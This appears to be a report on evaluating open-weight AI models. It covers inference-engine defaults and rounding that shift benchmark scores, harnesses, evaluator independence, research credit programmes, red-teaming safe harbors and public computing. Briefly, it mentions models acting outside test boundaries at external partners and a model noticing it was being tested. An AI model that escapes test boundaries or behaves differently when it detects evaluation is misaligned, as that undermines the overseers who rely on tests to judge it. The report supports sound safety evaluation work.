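Most of the largest gaps came from settings, which anyone can fix once they know about them. Ollama and LMDeploy sometimes added an extra marker at the start of the prompt. Ollama did this even when users switched on an option that should have left the prompt unchanged. Removing the marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score on Ollama from 74.3% to 82.6%.

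Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. This can prevent loops in a chat, but a model solving a mathematics problem has to repeat numbers. Turning off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score from 61.9% to 73.5%.

Pape and colleagues tested each correction separately. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, removing the marker gained 7.4 points and removing the penalty gained 11.7. These gains add up to 19.1 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

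Once LMDeploy's extra marker was removed, transformers and the four engines other than Ollama all scored between 78.2% and 78.5% for this model, a difference of three questions. That leaves little variation that rounding could explain, at least on GSM8K.

The evaluator can check for these defaults with almost no effort by printing the exact tokens that reach the model and recording every setting that affects how the engine picks the next token.

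### How rounding changes an answer

Engines can still produce different outputs when every setting matches, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078.

- Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
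- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds the parts in parallel. Engines split the sums differently, and even the same engine may change the split when it handles more requests at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they build up from layer to layer.

The most likely token usually stays the same between runs. But Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%, so the engine chose "have" instead. Every later token then depends on a different text.

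*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 350 prompts run one at a time with its answers to the same prompts under ordinary server traffic, using 512 tokens per answer. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

Reasoning models are less stable because their long answers give more chances for such a change. Yuan and colleagues tested one DeepSeek model with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics competition and 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

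Rounding therefore acts mostly like random noise, and using more questions reduces it. Pape and colleagues likewise found no speed optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores. A repetition penalty, however, pushes many answers in the same direction, so adding questions doesn't reduce its effect.

Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Storing the weights in 32 bits doubles the memory they need, so the researchers also wrote a version that stores them in 16 bits and calculates in 32. They recommend 32-bit calculation for anyone who reports a single run. For evaluators who can do several runs, they recommend sampling at random and publishing the average with error bars.

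### The price of identical output

Some evaluators want the same prompt to produce exactly the same answer every time, for instance to investigate a disputed result. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that this rarely happens on a busy server because the batch size varies with the load. Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size.

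The fixed order keeps the GPU from using the fastest method. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), jobs took 34% longer on average with the two faster attention options, compared with 61.5% longer for Thinking Machines' first version. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown on a shared server. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but their combined speed dropped to 415 if one of them needed deterministic output. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

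At these rates, a job that normally takes $100 of GPU time would cost about $134, $224 or $385. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only 1.8% extra delay, but that figure comes from its developers' own test. Zhao and colleagues' method avoids part of the cost by padding batches to a fixed size, which allows it to keep most of the fast calculations. It raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the usual deterministic approach.

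Deterministic modes can also fail to reproduce results exactly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vLLM and SGLang produced identical internal scores for the same text under different conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, one version of that mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. The paper's own engine passed every test, but it doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models or more than one GPU, so it can't run Kimi K3.

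A deterministic engine can also be consistently wrong. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned the same meaningless token would be deterministic. For most evaluations, the money is better spent on ordinary runs. At the speeds Gond and colleagues report, one deterministic run costs as much as two ordinary ones, which would show how much the score varies.

### Inspect, LM Evaluation Harness and HELM

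General harnesses save evaluators from writing their own code for every benchmark. AISI released Inspect, one such harness, in May 2024. AISI's *Inspect* documentation describes a test as a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver controls how the model works on each item, including any agent scaffold, and the scorer grades the result. The same test can run on a hosted API, transformers, vLLM, Ollama or llama.cpp, which makes it easy to compare engines.

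METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. According to AISI, Apollo Research, another AI evaluation group, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, says on its *Inspect Evals* page that it maintains the collection and accepts code only from approved contributors. Anyone else who finds a faulty test can report it and upload logs that show the problem.

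The research group EleutherAI released version 0.4.12 of LM Evaluation Harness in May 2026 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). The harness covers more than 60 benchmarks, and its documentation lists published prompts, version numbers and shareable configuration files among its features. However, users can change the prompt format when they start a run, and since December 2025 they have had to install the engine separately. Evaluators who report only that they used this harness therefore leave out the prompt format and the engine, both of which can change the score.

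Stanford's HELM standardises datasets, access to models and measures beyond accuracy, such as bias. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since June 2026 and add no new features or leaderboard results. Evaluators can still use it to compare a model with older ones, but it has no official scores for the latest releases, and some tests may break as outside APIs change.

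A different scaffold or prompt can change a model's score on the same benchmark. This happened with DeepSeek V3 on GAIA and probably in CAISI's tests on SWE-Bench Verified. Costs can vary even more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites Exgentic's $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, in which the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

### What papers say about their software

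Readers often can't find out which engine produced a result. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to read the likely candidates and identify 9,018 that ran open-weight models, then checked samples of its decisions by hand.

Three-quarters of those papers linked to code or a project page. Among the 2,257 that did not, only 36% named the engine. Of the 6,098 papers that linked directly to GitHub, 460 led to repositories that had been deleted or contained no code, and another 1,778 had code but no list of the software it needed. That leaves 3,860 papers, or 43% of the total, with such a list. This share overstates how many papers fully specify their software, because a list may include vLLM without a version number.

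Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the engine and its version, the exact model files and precision, the hardware, the prompt template and all decoding settings. They also ask for results on each question, so others can see where two runs differ. An evaluator already has this information, and publishing it takes a few minutes.

### Should evaluators always use reference tools?

The argument for using the specified tools is that they make an outside evaluator's score comparable with the developer's published one. If the evaluator uses different tools and gets a lower score, nobody can tell whether the model or the software is responsible, and the developer can dismiss an embarrassing safety result as a faulty set-up. Few evaluators have time to investigate every engine, so a simple rule would prevent many mistakes.

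The rule is practical only if evaluators can afford the reference tools. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is a reasonable assumption. In Pape and colleagues' tests, transformers generated 76 tokens per second and the fastest engine generated 113. For Qwen3 30B the figures were 12 and 137, so the reference tool would cost about 11 times as much. The gap is probably wider with many requests at once, which the fast engines handle especially well. An evaluator can avoid most of that cost by using the reference tool only on a random sample.

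It also assumes that the reference tools can load the model. A 2024 copy of the LM Evaluation Harness instructions on Ecosyste.ms recommends hosting the 405-billion-parameter Llama on vLLM and connecting the harness to it. *Distributed vLLM Inference*, from the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer, likewise explains how to use vLLM for models that need several machines. For Kimi K3, vLLM and SGLang support was ready on the day the weights were released, so a fast engine is in practice the reference. The evaluator can still check the engine's results against the developer's published scores or API.

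A more serious problem is that reference tools may not show a model's full ability. The benchmark author may have built the scaffold around another company's model, while the tested model's developer recommends a different prompt. Following the benchmark author could then make a dangerous model look weak. The best solution is to run the reference set-up for comparison, then run a separate test with tools that suit the model. The evaluator should decide in advance how much tuning to do, because trying ten set-ups and publishing the best score would exaggerate the model's ability.

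Reference results may also differ from what users experience, just as results for the weights can differ from those for a hosted service. Someone who runs a model with Ollama on a desktop also gets Ollama's repetition penalty, so a test on Ollama is the right one for that person.

Finally, the reference may be wrong. Llama.cpp does some of its additions in 32 bits, so it can be more precise than the transformers library running in 16 bits. Benchmark code has faults too. In the original version of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to the EvalEval survey. An evaluator who used that code unchanged would have reproduced the error.

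"Always" is therefore too strong, but the rule holds up well for prompts and decoding settings, which cost almost nothing to match and caused the largest gaps in the CISPA study. A fast alternative engine is fine if the evaluator checks it against the reference. The benchmark author's harness matters most when the evaluator wants to compare a new score with a published one.

### Spending $5,000 on two engines

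Suppose an evaluator has $5,000 and wants to know how Qwen3 Thinking 30B would score with transformers on a test of 14,000 questions, with answers averaging 10,000 tokens. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour in September. At Pape and colleagues' speeds of 13 tokens per second on transformers and 152 on SGLang, each answer would cost about 71 cents on transformers and 6 cents on SGLang. The full test would cost about $9,900 on transformers and $840 on SGLang.

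The evaluator can combine the two (the results here are invented):

1. Run 50 questions on both engines, compare the exact tokens and settings, and correct any hidden defaults. This costs about $40.
2. Run all 14,000 questions on SGLang for $840. The model gets 58% right.
3. Choose 3,000 of the questions at random and run them on transformers for $2,130.
4. Compare the two engines on those 3,000. The model is right only on transformers for 90 questions and right only on SGLang for 30, so transformers scores (90 − 30) / 3,000 = 2 points higher.
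5. Add the 2 points to the SGLang score, for an estimate of 60%.

The 95% margin of error for that estimate is:

1.96 × √[(d − D²) × (1/n − 1/N)]

Here d is the share of sampled questions on which only one engine's answer was right (0.04), D is the difference in scores (0.02), n is the sample size and N is the size of the whole test. The resulting margin is ±0.6 points. Spending the entire $5,000 on transformers would have covered about 7,000 questions, with a margin of ±0.8 points. The combined plan costs about $3,000 and leaves $2,000 for judging, staff time or a second prompt format.

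The saving depends on how often the engines disagree. If one engine were right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions, the combined margin would be ±1.2 points, no better than spending the same $3,000 on transformers alone. The evaluator can estimate the disagreement rate from the first few hundred pairs before paying for the rest. The correction applies only to this model and test, because the gaps in the CISPA study varied widely between models and benchmarks.

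A random sample may contain too few rare failures to compare the engines. If the 14,000 items were harmful requests and the model complied with 0.2% of them, a random sample of 3,000 would include only about six such cases. The evaluator could instead take all of the roughly 28 requests that the model complied with on SGLang and rerun them on transformers for around $20. Rerunning a random sample of the refused requests would then show whether transformers produces failures that the SGLang run missed.

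## Access programmes, donated credits and independence

The evaluator in that example can spend the $5,000 on any engine and publish the results, whatever they are. Free credits and special access usually carry conditions and often come from a company that the results could embarrass.

### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator may be independent in some respects but not others. The table separates four kinds of independence and shows how each changes for someone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware.

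| Kind | What to ask | Effect of running the weights oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Does anyone with a stake in the result pay for the work? | None, and the hardware adds to the bill |
| Access | Can anyone stop the evaluator from running the model? | Large, because no company has to approve or serve each run |
| Method | Does the evaluator choose the tests and keep them private? | Large, because the prompts stay on the evaluator's machines |
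| Publication | Can anyone delay, change or block the report? | Large, because the evaluator needs no testing contract with the developer |

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" that would be expensive to replace. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, cites free model access as one reason METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Several developers provide this access even when METR isn't working on a particular evaluation.

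The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes between assessors who check a developer's own tests and assessors who apply their own methods. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss only checked OpenAI's tests. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it asked for a review because harmful training on that scale needs infrastructure and expertise that few outsiders have. The cost of computing therefore directly reduced the reviewers' independence.

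Evaluators also need to keep their tests private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without this privacy, their independence and results are hard to trust. A developer that serves the model receives every prompt, so it could learn to recognise the test or train the next model on the questions. Using another company's API keeps the prompts from the developer, but that company still sees them.

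Publication terms vary widely. Contract excerpts OpenAI has published require outside testers of unreleased models to get written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit the review to those grounds. In another excerpt, the confidentiality rules don't apply to academic findings about models already on general release.

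Anthropic (2026) accepted narrower limits in a pilot that let three research groups, including METR, study how people use Claude. It could object only on grounds of user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. The agreements allowed the groups to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. However, the pilot covered usage data, not safety tests of a model, and Anthropic chose the groups.

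### The argument about dependence

Open weights should make evaluators more independent of the companies they judge, but the cost of running a large model complicates this. The argument has four premises:

1. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the company it judges can cut off its access.
2. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do that.
3. Many evaluators can't afford to run a large model, so they depend on hosts, credit donors and the makers of judge models.
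4. Those companies can cut an evaluator off too.

If all four premises are true, publishing the weights makes evaluators with enough GPUs independent, while the others mostly replace one dependence with several smaller ones. The cost of running Kimi K3 supports the premise that many evaluators can't host large models, but the other three need more checking.

### Does the fear of losing access make evaluators lenient?

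In July 2026, some people who test AI companies' models before release told Axios they were getting days for work that used to get weeks. They often shared one rate-limited connection with other testers, which left too little capacity for a large evaluation before launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed this on companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

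Chan knows this pressure first-hand, but Axios gives no example of a tester who softened a finding. The pressure may act less directly, by changing what evaluators choose to test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports from informal discussions that researchers had an incentive to study less important risks because they didn't know how companies would react. They might, for example, choose milder attacks or test text instead of images and tools. They could then report every score accurately but miss the model's worst behaviour.

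Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these discussions left out anyone already deterred by the uncertainty. They also say that researchers with contacts at OpenAI seemed to have a better chance of getting into its programmes. They did not measure this, but it would give researchers another reason to avoid offending the company.

Evaluators also have reasons to be strict. Missing a serious danger would damage their reputation, and OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on the results. But a company that pays for an evaluation with unfavourable results can still choose a different evaluator next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and observe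 a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry.

Nobody seems to have measured whether evaluators who depend on a developer score its models more favourably. The evidence suggests that these evaluators have a reason to be lenient, but it isn't enough to estimate how lenient they are.

Developers have security reasons for restricting access, as well as an interest in avoiding criticism. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists risks such as model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after a test ends. The report came from RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted outside the intended boundaries of tests at two external partners. Some cyber evaluations use models with lowered safeguards, so a developer has good reason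 to control who runs those models and where.

#### Which complaints apply to open-weight models

The testers' complaints in Axios are about closed models. After an open-weight release, evaluators no longer face the short deadline, because they can spend a year testing the same files. Rate limits remain a problem on hosted APIs, but evaluators can use another host or rent GPUs.

Until an open-weight model is released, outside evaluators depend on its developer for access, much as they do with closed models. UK AISI and CAISI could run only selected tests on Kimi K3 while Moonshot still held the weights. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, outside testers need access long before the weights are released, so releasing them doesn't meet that need.

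Chan's remark also applies to evaluators who want early access to a developer's next model, and to those who use closed models for grading or comparison, even when the model they are testing is open.

### Can a developer cut off someone who has the weights?

In practice, a developer can't disable a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Longpre and colleagues found that safety research in 2024 concentrated on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Researchers liked Llama because they could attack it on their own machines without losing an account.

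A licence still gives the developer some legal power. Llama 2's licence ended the rights of anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, and could withdraw permission to use even an open model. If it did, the files would keep working, but a university's lawyers might stop the project.

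Neither power gives a developer nearly as much control as a company has over an API account. Open weights therefore largely remove the developer's power to cut off an evaluator from a model that is already public, though the developer can still leave a critic out of early testing for the next one.

### Are hosts easy to replace?

If one host refuses to run a test, an evaluator may be able to use another. At least 15 companies serve gpt-oss-120b. Suppose an evaluator has five possible hosts, and each has a 30% chance of refusing a particular test. If the hosts decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

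But many hosts have similar rules, so their decisions aren't independent. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* policy bars customers from testing models for jailbreaks or other adversarial weaknesses without prior approval, on the grounds that most model and provider terms don't support such tests. Customers who test without approval risk bans from individual providers or from the whole platform. An evaluator who reaches all five hosts through OpenRouter could therefore lose access to all of them at once.

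Approval is at OpenRouter's discretion and generally takes five business days. Applicants have to name the models, hosts and types of attack, and OpenRouter uses this information to coordinate with the hosts. That is reasonable for preventing misuse, but the hosts may then know about the test in advance, so an evaluator testing a host's filter can't be sure that it works the same way for ordinary customers.

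Switching hosts partway through an evaluation can also cost money. An evaluator who loses an account halfway through 3,000 short questions to Kimi K3 can start again elsewhere for $45. Restarting ten full-length attempts at a simulated network attack could cost up to $3,000. Continuing on the new host instead would mix results from two services.

A company that hosts dozens of models loses little if one of them gets a bad safety report, so it has less reason than the developer to punish the evaluator. Its main worries are misuse and legal trouble. Dependence on such a host is therefore more likely to keep an evaluator away from dangerous topics than to make the verdict more lenient. The exception is the developer's own API, where the developer is also the host.

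Evaluators can replace a host fairly easily when testing honesty, bias or ordinary ability, but they can't count on finding another that allows tests involving jailbreaks, cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### How an auditor lost his OpenAI key

The Anzen audit of Kimi K3 shows that a company can interrupt an evaluation of a model it neither made nor hosts. Agarwal used OpenAI's API for his main judge, GPT-5.4, and for a comparison model, GPT-4o.

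Agarwal says he sent OpenAI material from WMDP-bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on 6 August 2026. On 8 August he sent answers from another test, labelled HBP, for grading. His key last worked shortly before 07:00 UTC that day, and he found it revoked a little over an hour later. The stated reason was "prohibitive biological use". He published the audit two days later.

He checked the logs of every test that used the key and found no refused or shortened answers he could attribute to the revocation. A content filter had stopped one GPT-4o answer. He refers to the "old key", which suggests he later had another.

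This account comes only from Agarwal, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI wanted to suppress the audit. A system that flags dangerous biology questions will also flag an evaluator's questions, because they are meant to resemble those an attacker might ask. Agarwal calls this an "auditability finding", meaning that safeguards against misuse can also block attempts to measure the danger.

#### Judge models and comparison models

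An evaluator who loses a judge model can switch to another, but the results may change. In all 100 runs that Agarwal read himself, K3 said it was being tested, but GPT-5.4 detected this in only 93 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73. If he had lost GPT-5.4 early and relied on Sonnet alone, the measured rate would have been 20 points lower. He attributes the missed cases to the judges seeing only 6,000 characters of each run, so longer extracts might have narrowed the gap.

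Evaluators can protect themselves by saving every answer before grading, so that a second judge can grade the same text. They can also use an open-weight judge such as gpt-oss-120b, which cost about $550 a week to run on a single H100 at September prices. No company could revoke access to it, but the evaluator would first have to compare its grades with a person's. Leaving the biology tests until last would also limit the damage from a ban.

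Comparison models are harder to replace. An evaluator testing whether K3 is safer than GPT-4o needs GPT-4o itself. It may be available through another company, such as Microsoft, but that company will have its own rules. Some comparisons may not be possible through an ordinary account. For example, Anthropic blocks professional biology and drug development queries on its Fable models.

Comparisons with closed models also raise again the worry that evaluators will be lenient toward companies they depend on. In Agarwal's audit, OpenAI supplied the main judge and one of the models being compared, and could end the auditor's access to both. An evaluator who wants to compare an open-weight model with the best closed ones therefore still has to stay on good terms with their developers.

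### What the credit programmes offer

Several companies give researchers free credits, but few of the programmes are meant for safety testing. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on responsible deployment, risk and the effects of AI on society. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to people actively affiliated with a university or research organisation, and to non-profits that do research. Recipients can't top up a grant, extend it or take it to a new employer, but they can apply again.

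Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program provides free credits for research on the safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority. Its AI for Science programme gives larger grants and focuses on biology and other sciences. Neither programme gives access to unreleased models.

Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes a programme for academics whose areas of interest include safety evaluations. The programme offers higher rate limits as well as credits, which would help with the bottleneck that testers described to Axios. Google also gives academics credits for its cloud service, which can pay for GPUs. It asks applicants for a research proposal and a cost estimate, according to its *Application guidelines*.

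| Programme | Who can apply | Maximum | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access | Academics, research organisations and non-profits | $1,000 | 12 months | Every three months |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientists at research institutions | $20,000 | 6 months | Monthly |
| Anthropic AI for Science, after its 2026 expansion | Any researcher | $50,000 per project | Not given | Not given |
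| Google Gemini Academic Program | Academics | Not given | Not given | Monthly |
| Google Cloud research credits (2024 terms) | Academics and non-profit research institutions | $5,000, or $1,000 for PhD students | 12 months | 6–8 weeks |

Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, offered academics GPUs or hosted models through a programme that no longer takes applications. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai don't appear to run comparable programmes for safety testers. They give away the weights, but evaluators have to find their own compute.

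Access programmes often exclude individuals who work alone. OpenAI and Google require applicants to be affiliated with an institution, and Google does not give cloud credits to for-profit institutions. A small auditing company may therefore have to pay full price for work that a university could do with free credits.

#### Permitted tests and publication

None of the main API programmes clearly protects tests that break the company's ordinary rules. OpenAI lists misuse and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) among the subjects it wants to support, but researchers remain bound by its usage policies, and anyone who loses access has to appeal through the help centre. Anthropic says that AI for Science participants who do red teaming get no exemption, and that it will act when an organisation's prompts reach its thresholds for violations. Google can grant and remove Gemini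 credits at its discretion.

The publication terms look better than those for unreleased models. The programme pages for OpenAI's credits, AI for Science and Gemini list no requirement that recipients submit their findings for approval, although OpenAI refers applicants to a separate publication policy. These evaluators are more likely to lose access in the middle of a test than to have their report vetoed.

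#### Free access for scientists

The companies give away far more for scientific work. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give these academics free access to its most advanced models through 2027, and that each can invite four collaborators. If all of them invited four, half a million people would have free access. Anthropic has opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists.

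These offers are meant for people using AI in research and do little for people testing it, because a chat subscription is designed for a person typing, while an evaluation harness sends thousands of requests through an API. The offers do suggest that the $1,000 limit is a choice about priorities, since a company that can give 100,000 academics free access could probably afford larger grants for a few hundred safety evaluators.

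### What the credits would buy

Evaluators of Kimi K3 can use credits for a closed developer's API to run judge models, simulated users and comparison models, which may make up most of the cost. When researchers tested Kimi K2 for sycophancy, the simulated user and the judge accounted for $17.07 of the $19.74 total. Evaluators can't use these credits to pay another company to run Kimi K3 itself.

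An OpenAI grant of $1,000 would cover many short tests of that kind. It would also cover running one typical agent on the main HAL benchmarks, at a median cost of about $800. But at $66 per paper, it would pay for grading only 15 of the 20 papers in PaperBench, and running the agent would cost extra.

Anthropic offers $50,000, more than the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on all their HAL runs, but only to projects that count as high-impact science. Computer science is on Anthropic's list of fields, so some evaluation research might qualify, but the programme also screens proposals for biosecurity risks.

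Google's cloud credits are the most useful for open-weight models because they can pay for GPUs. At the September market price of $73 an hour for 16 H200s, a $5,000 grant would run K3 for about 68 hours. Large cloud companies may charge nearly twice the market price, which would cut this to about 35 hours, and setting up the model could take most of that time. The same grant would run gpt-oss-120b on one H100 for one to two months. Google says the credits are "not designed to fully fund research".

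In July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a well-funded evaluator, $600,000 for its computing budget. That is 600 times the most a researcher can get from one application to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program.

Timing is also a problem. If an evaluator had applied to every programme on 27 July 2026, the day K3's weights came out, Anthropic would have considered the application on 3 August. Google Cloud would probably have decided between 7 and 21 September, and OpenAI's credits would have arrived in October or November. Evaluators can apply before they know which model they will test, but the credits may then expire before a suitable model appears.

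#### Pooling the companies' money

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the first members together. Evaluators would then no longer depend on a single company for their income. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

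A common fund would suit closed models better than open-weight ones. If most of the money came from closed developers, it would pay for tests of free models that compete with theirs. Evaluators might then have a reason to be too harsh, because closed developers benefit when open-weight models look dangerous. Giving donors no say over which models are tested and publishing the complete logs would both reduce this problem.

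### A safe harbor for testers

More money would not have kept Agarwal's key working. Longpre and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a promise by AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Suspended researchers could lose hundreds of dollars without a refund, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

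The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, the promise would cover civil claims for unauthorised computer access and for getting around technical protections on copyrighted works. A company can't promise immunity from criminal charges, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments to provide clear guidelines and protection where appropriate.

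Under the technical safe harbor, a company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. There are two ways to do this:

- Universities, non-profits or a public research body approve researchers in advance and give them API keys. The company can trace each key to the organisation, which is responsible for any misuse.
- The company restores accounts through an appeals process with published criteria, a deadline for replies and, ideally, independent reviewers.

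In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details private for an agreed period such as 90 days, and avoid harming users. The promise would cover behaviour that the usage policy forbids, since researchers have to request such behaviour to test a model's safeguards.

#### What companies have adopted

Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although its scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

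Anthropic now has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that can give approved users adjusted safeguards. This resembles approval in advance, but Anthropic sets the conditions itself, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted independent bodies to decide. OpenRouter's approval process has the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbors as a next step in January 2026, so the original proposal is far from standard practice.

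The proposal also leaves a gap for evaluators of open-weight models, because it protects only research into the behaviour of a company's own system. Agarwal's tests of GPT-4o would probably have qualified, but he used GPT-5.4 to grade answers from other models, which isn't research into GPT-5.4. To protect that work, a safe harbor would have to cover the use of a model as a judge. Companies that host open-weight models would also have to join, because Moonshot can't stop a host from closing a tester's account.

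#### Could impostors use the exemption?

The main objection to this protection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so someone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules could not claim it afterwards, even if they called themselves a researcher.

That is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because a court can examine the person's conduct before deciding, but it is weaker for the technical one. If an account stays open while someone reviews it, an attacker may get a dangerous response before any ban.

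Approving users in advance reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In an invented example, 50 real researchers and 950 impostors apply. If reviewers approve 90% of the researchers and 2% of the impostors, they let in 45 researchers and 19 impostors, so about 30% of the approved accounts belong to impostors. Requiring a university's support would keep most impostors from applying but would also exclude honest evaluators who work alone.

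The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because an attacker with enough GPUs can download the weights and avoid the host's rules. A host's filter still matters for attackers who can't afford to run K3 themselves, so hosts have some reason to be careful about exemptions.

Exemptions for closed models need more caution, since they might give an attacker something the public can't download. But the risk depends on what the exemption allows. An evaluator who uses GPT-5.4 as a judge already has the dangerous text and needs only a grade. OpenAI could let approved accounts submit such text and return only a score. An impostor would gain very little from that, and evaluators could keep grading biology tests.

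## Public and subsidised computing for evaluators

An evaluator whose account is safe still has to pay for computing. Several governments now give researchers free or discounted computing, mostly to help them develop AI or use it in science. Some of these schemes also accept safety tests, but few were designed mainly for them.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers time on public supercomputers and credits from AI companies. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of the foundation's research infrastructure.

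In September NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a new operations centre for NAIRR. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years and reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators. The award, which comes to $7 million a year, pays for coordination, a web portal and user support. Public supercomputer centres and companies provide the computing, and NSF counts more than 25 private partners. In 2025 UIDP, which promotes cooperation between universities and industry, put NSF's investment at $30 million and the companies' in-kind contributions at $80 million a year.

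Congress has been trying to write NAIRR into law since 2023. Senators introduced the latest version of the CREATE AI Act on 29 April 2026. The House version had cleared the full committee by June, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the House bill relies on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, so it would not add much public money.

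NAIRR is open to academic and non-profit organisations of any size, and commercial ones may qualify. Every user has to go through an eligible US-based organisation, so an individual can't apply alone. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as a sample project, which covers much of safety evaluation.

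However, the list of priorities no longer includes the word "safety". The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) quotes a call that named "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". The January 2026 list has "interpretability, security and trust". A well-written proposal could satisfy either, and the change in wording doesn't show that reviewers have become less willing to approve safety work.

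### Could a NAIRR award pay for a test of Kimi K3?

Public machines have good enough hardware for evaluating open-weight models. Dahan and colleagues list five with a total of 1,360 H100-generation GPUs. Kimi K3 runs on 32 H100s, which would be a much larger share of some of these machines than of others.

| Machine | H100-generation GPUs | Share that 32 GPUs would take |
|---|---|---|
| Vista (Texas) | 608 | 5% |
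| DeltaAI (Illinois) | 456 | 7% |
| Expanse AI (San Diego) | 136 | 24% |
| Bridges-2 (Pittsburgh) | 80 | 40% |
| Anvil AI (Purdue) | 80 | 40% |

Two weeks on 32 GPUs is about 10,750 GPU-hours, worth $35,000 at the September rental price of an H100. Only the two largest machines could easily spare that many GPUs at once. Supercomputers also usually queue jobs and limit how long each can run, which suits training better than keeping a model loaded for two weeks of agent runs.

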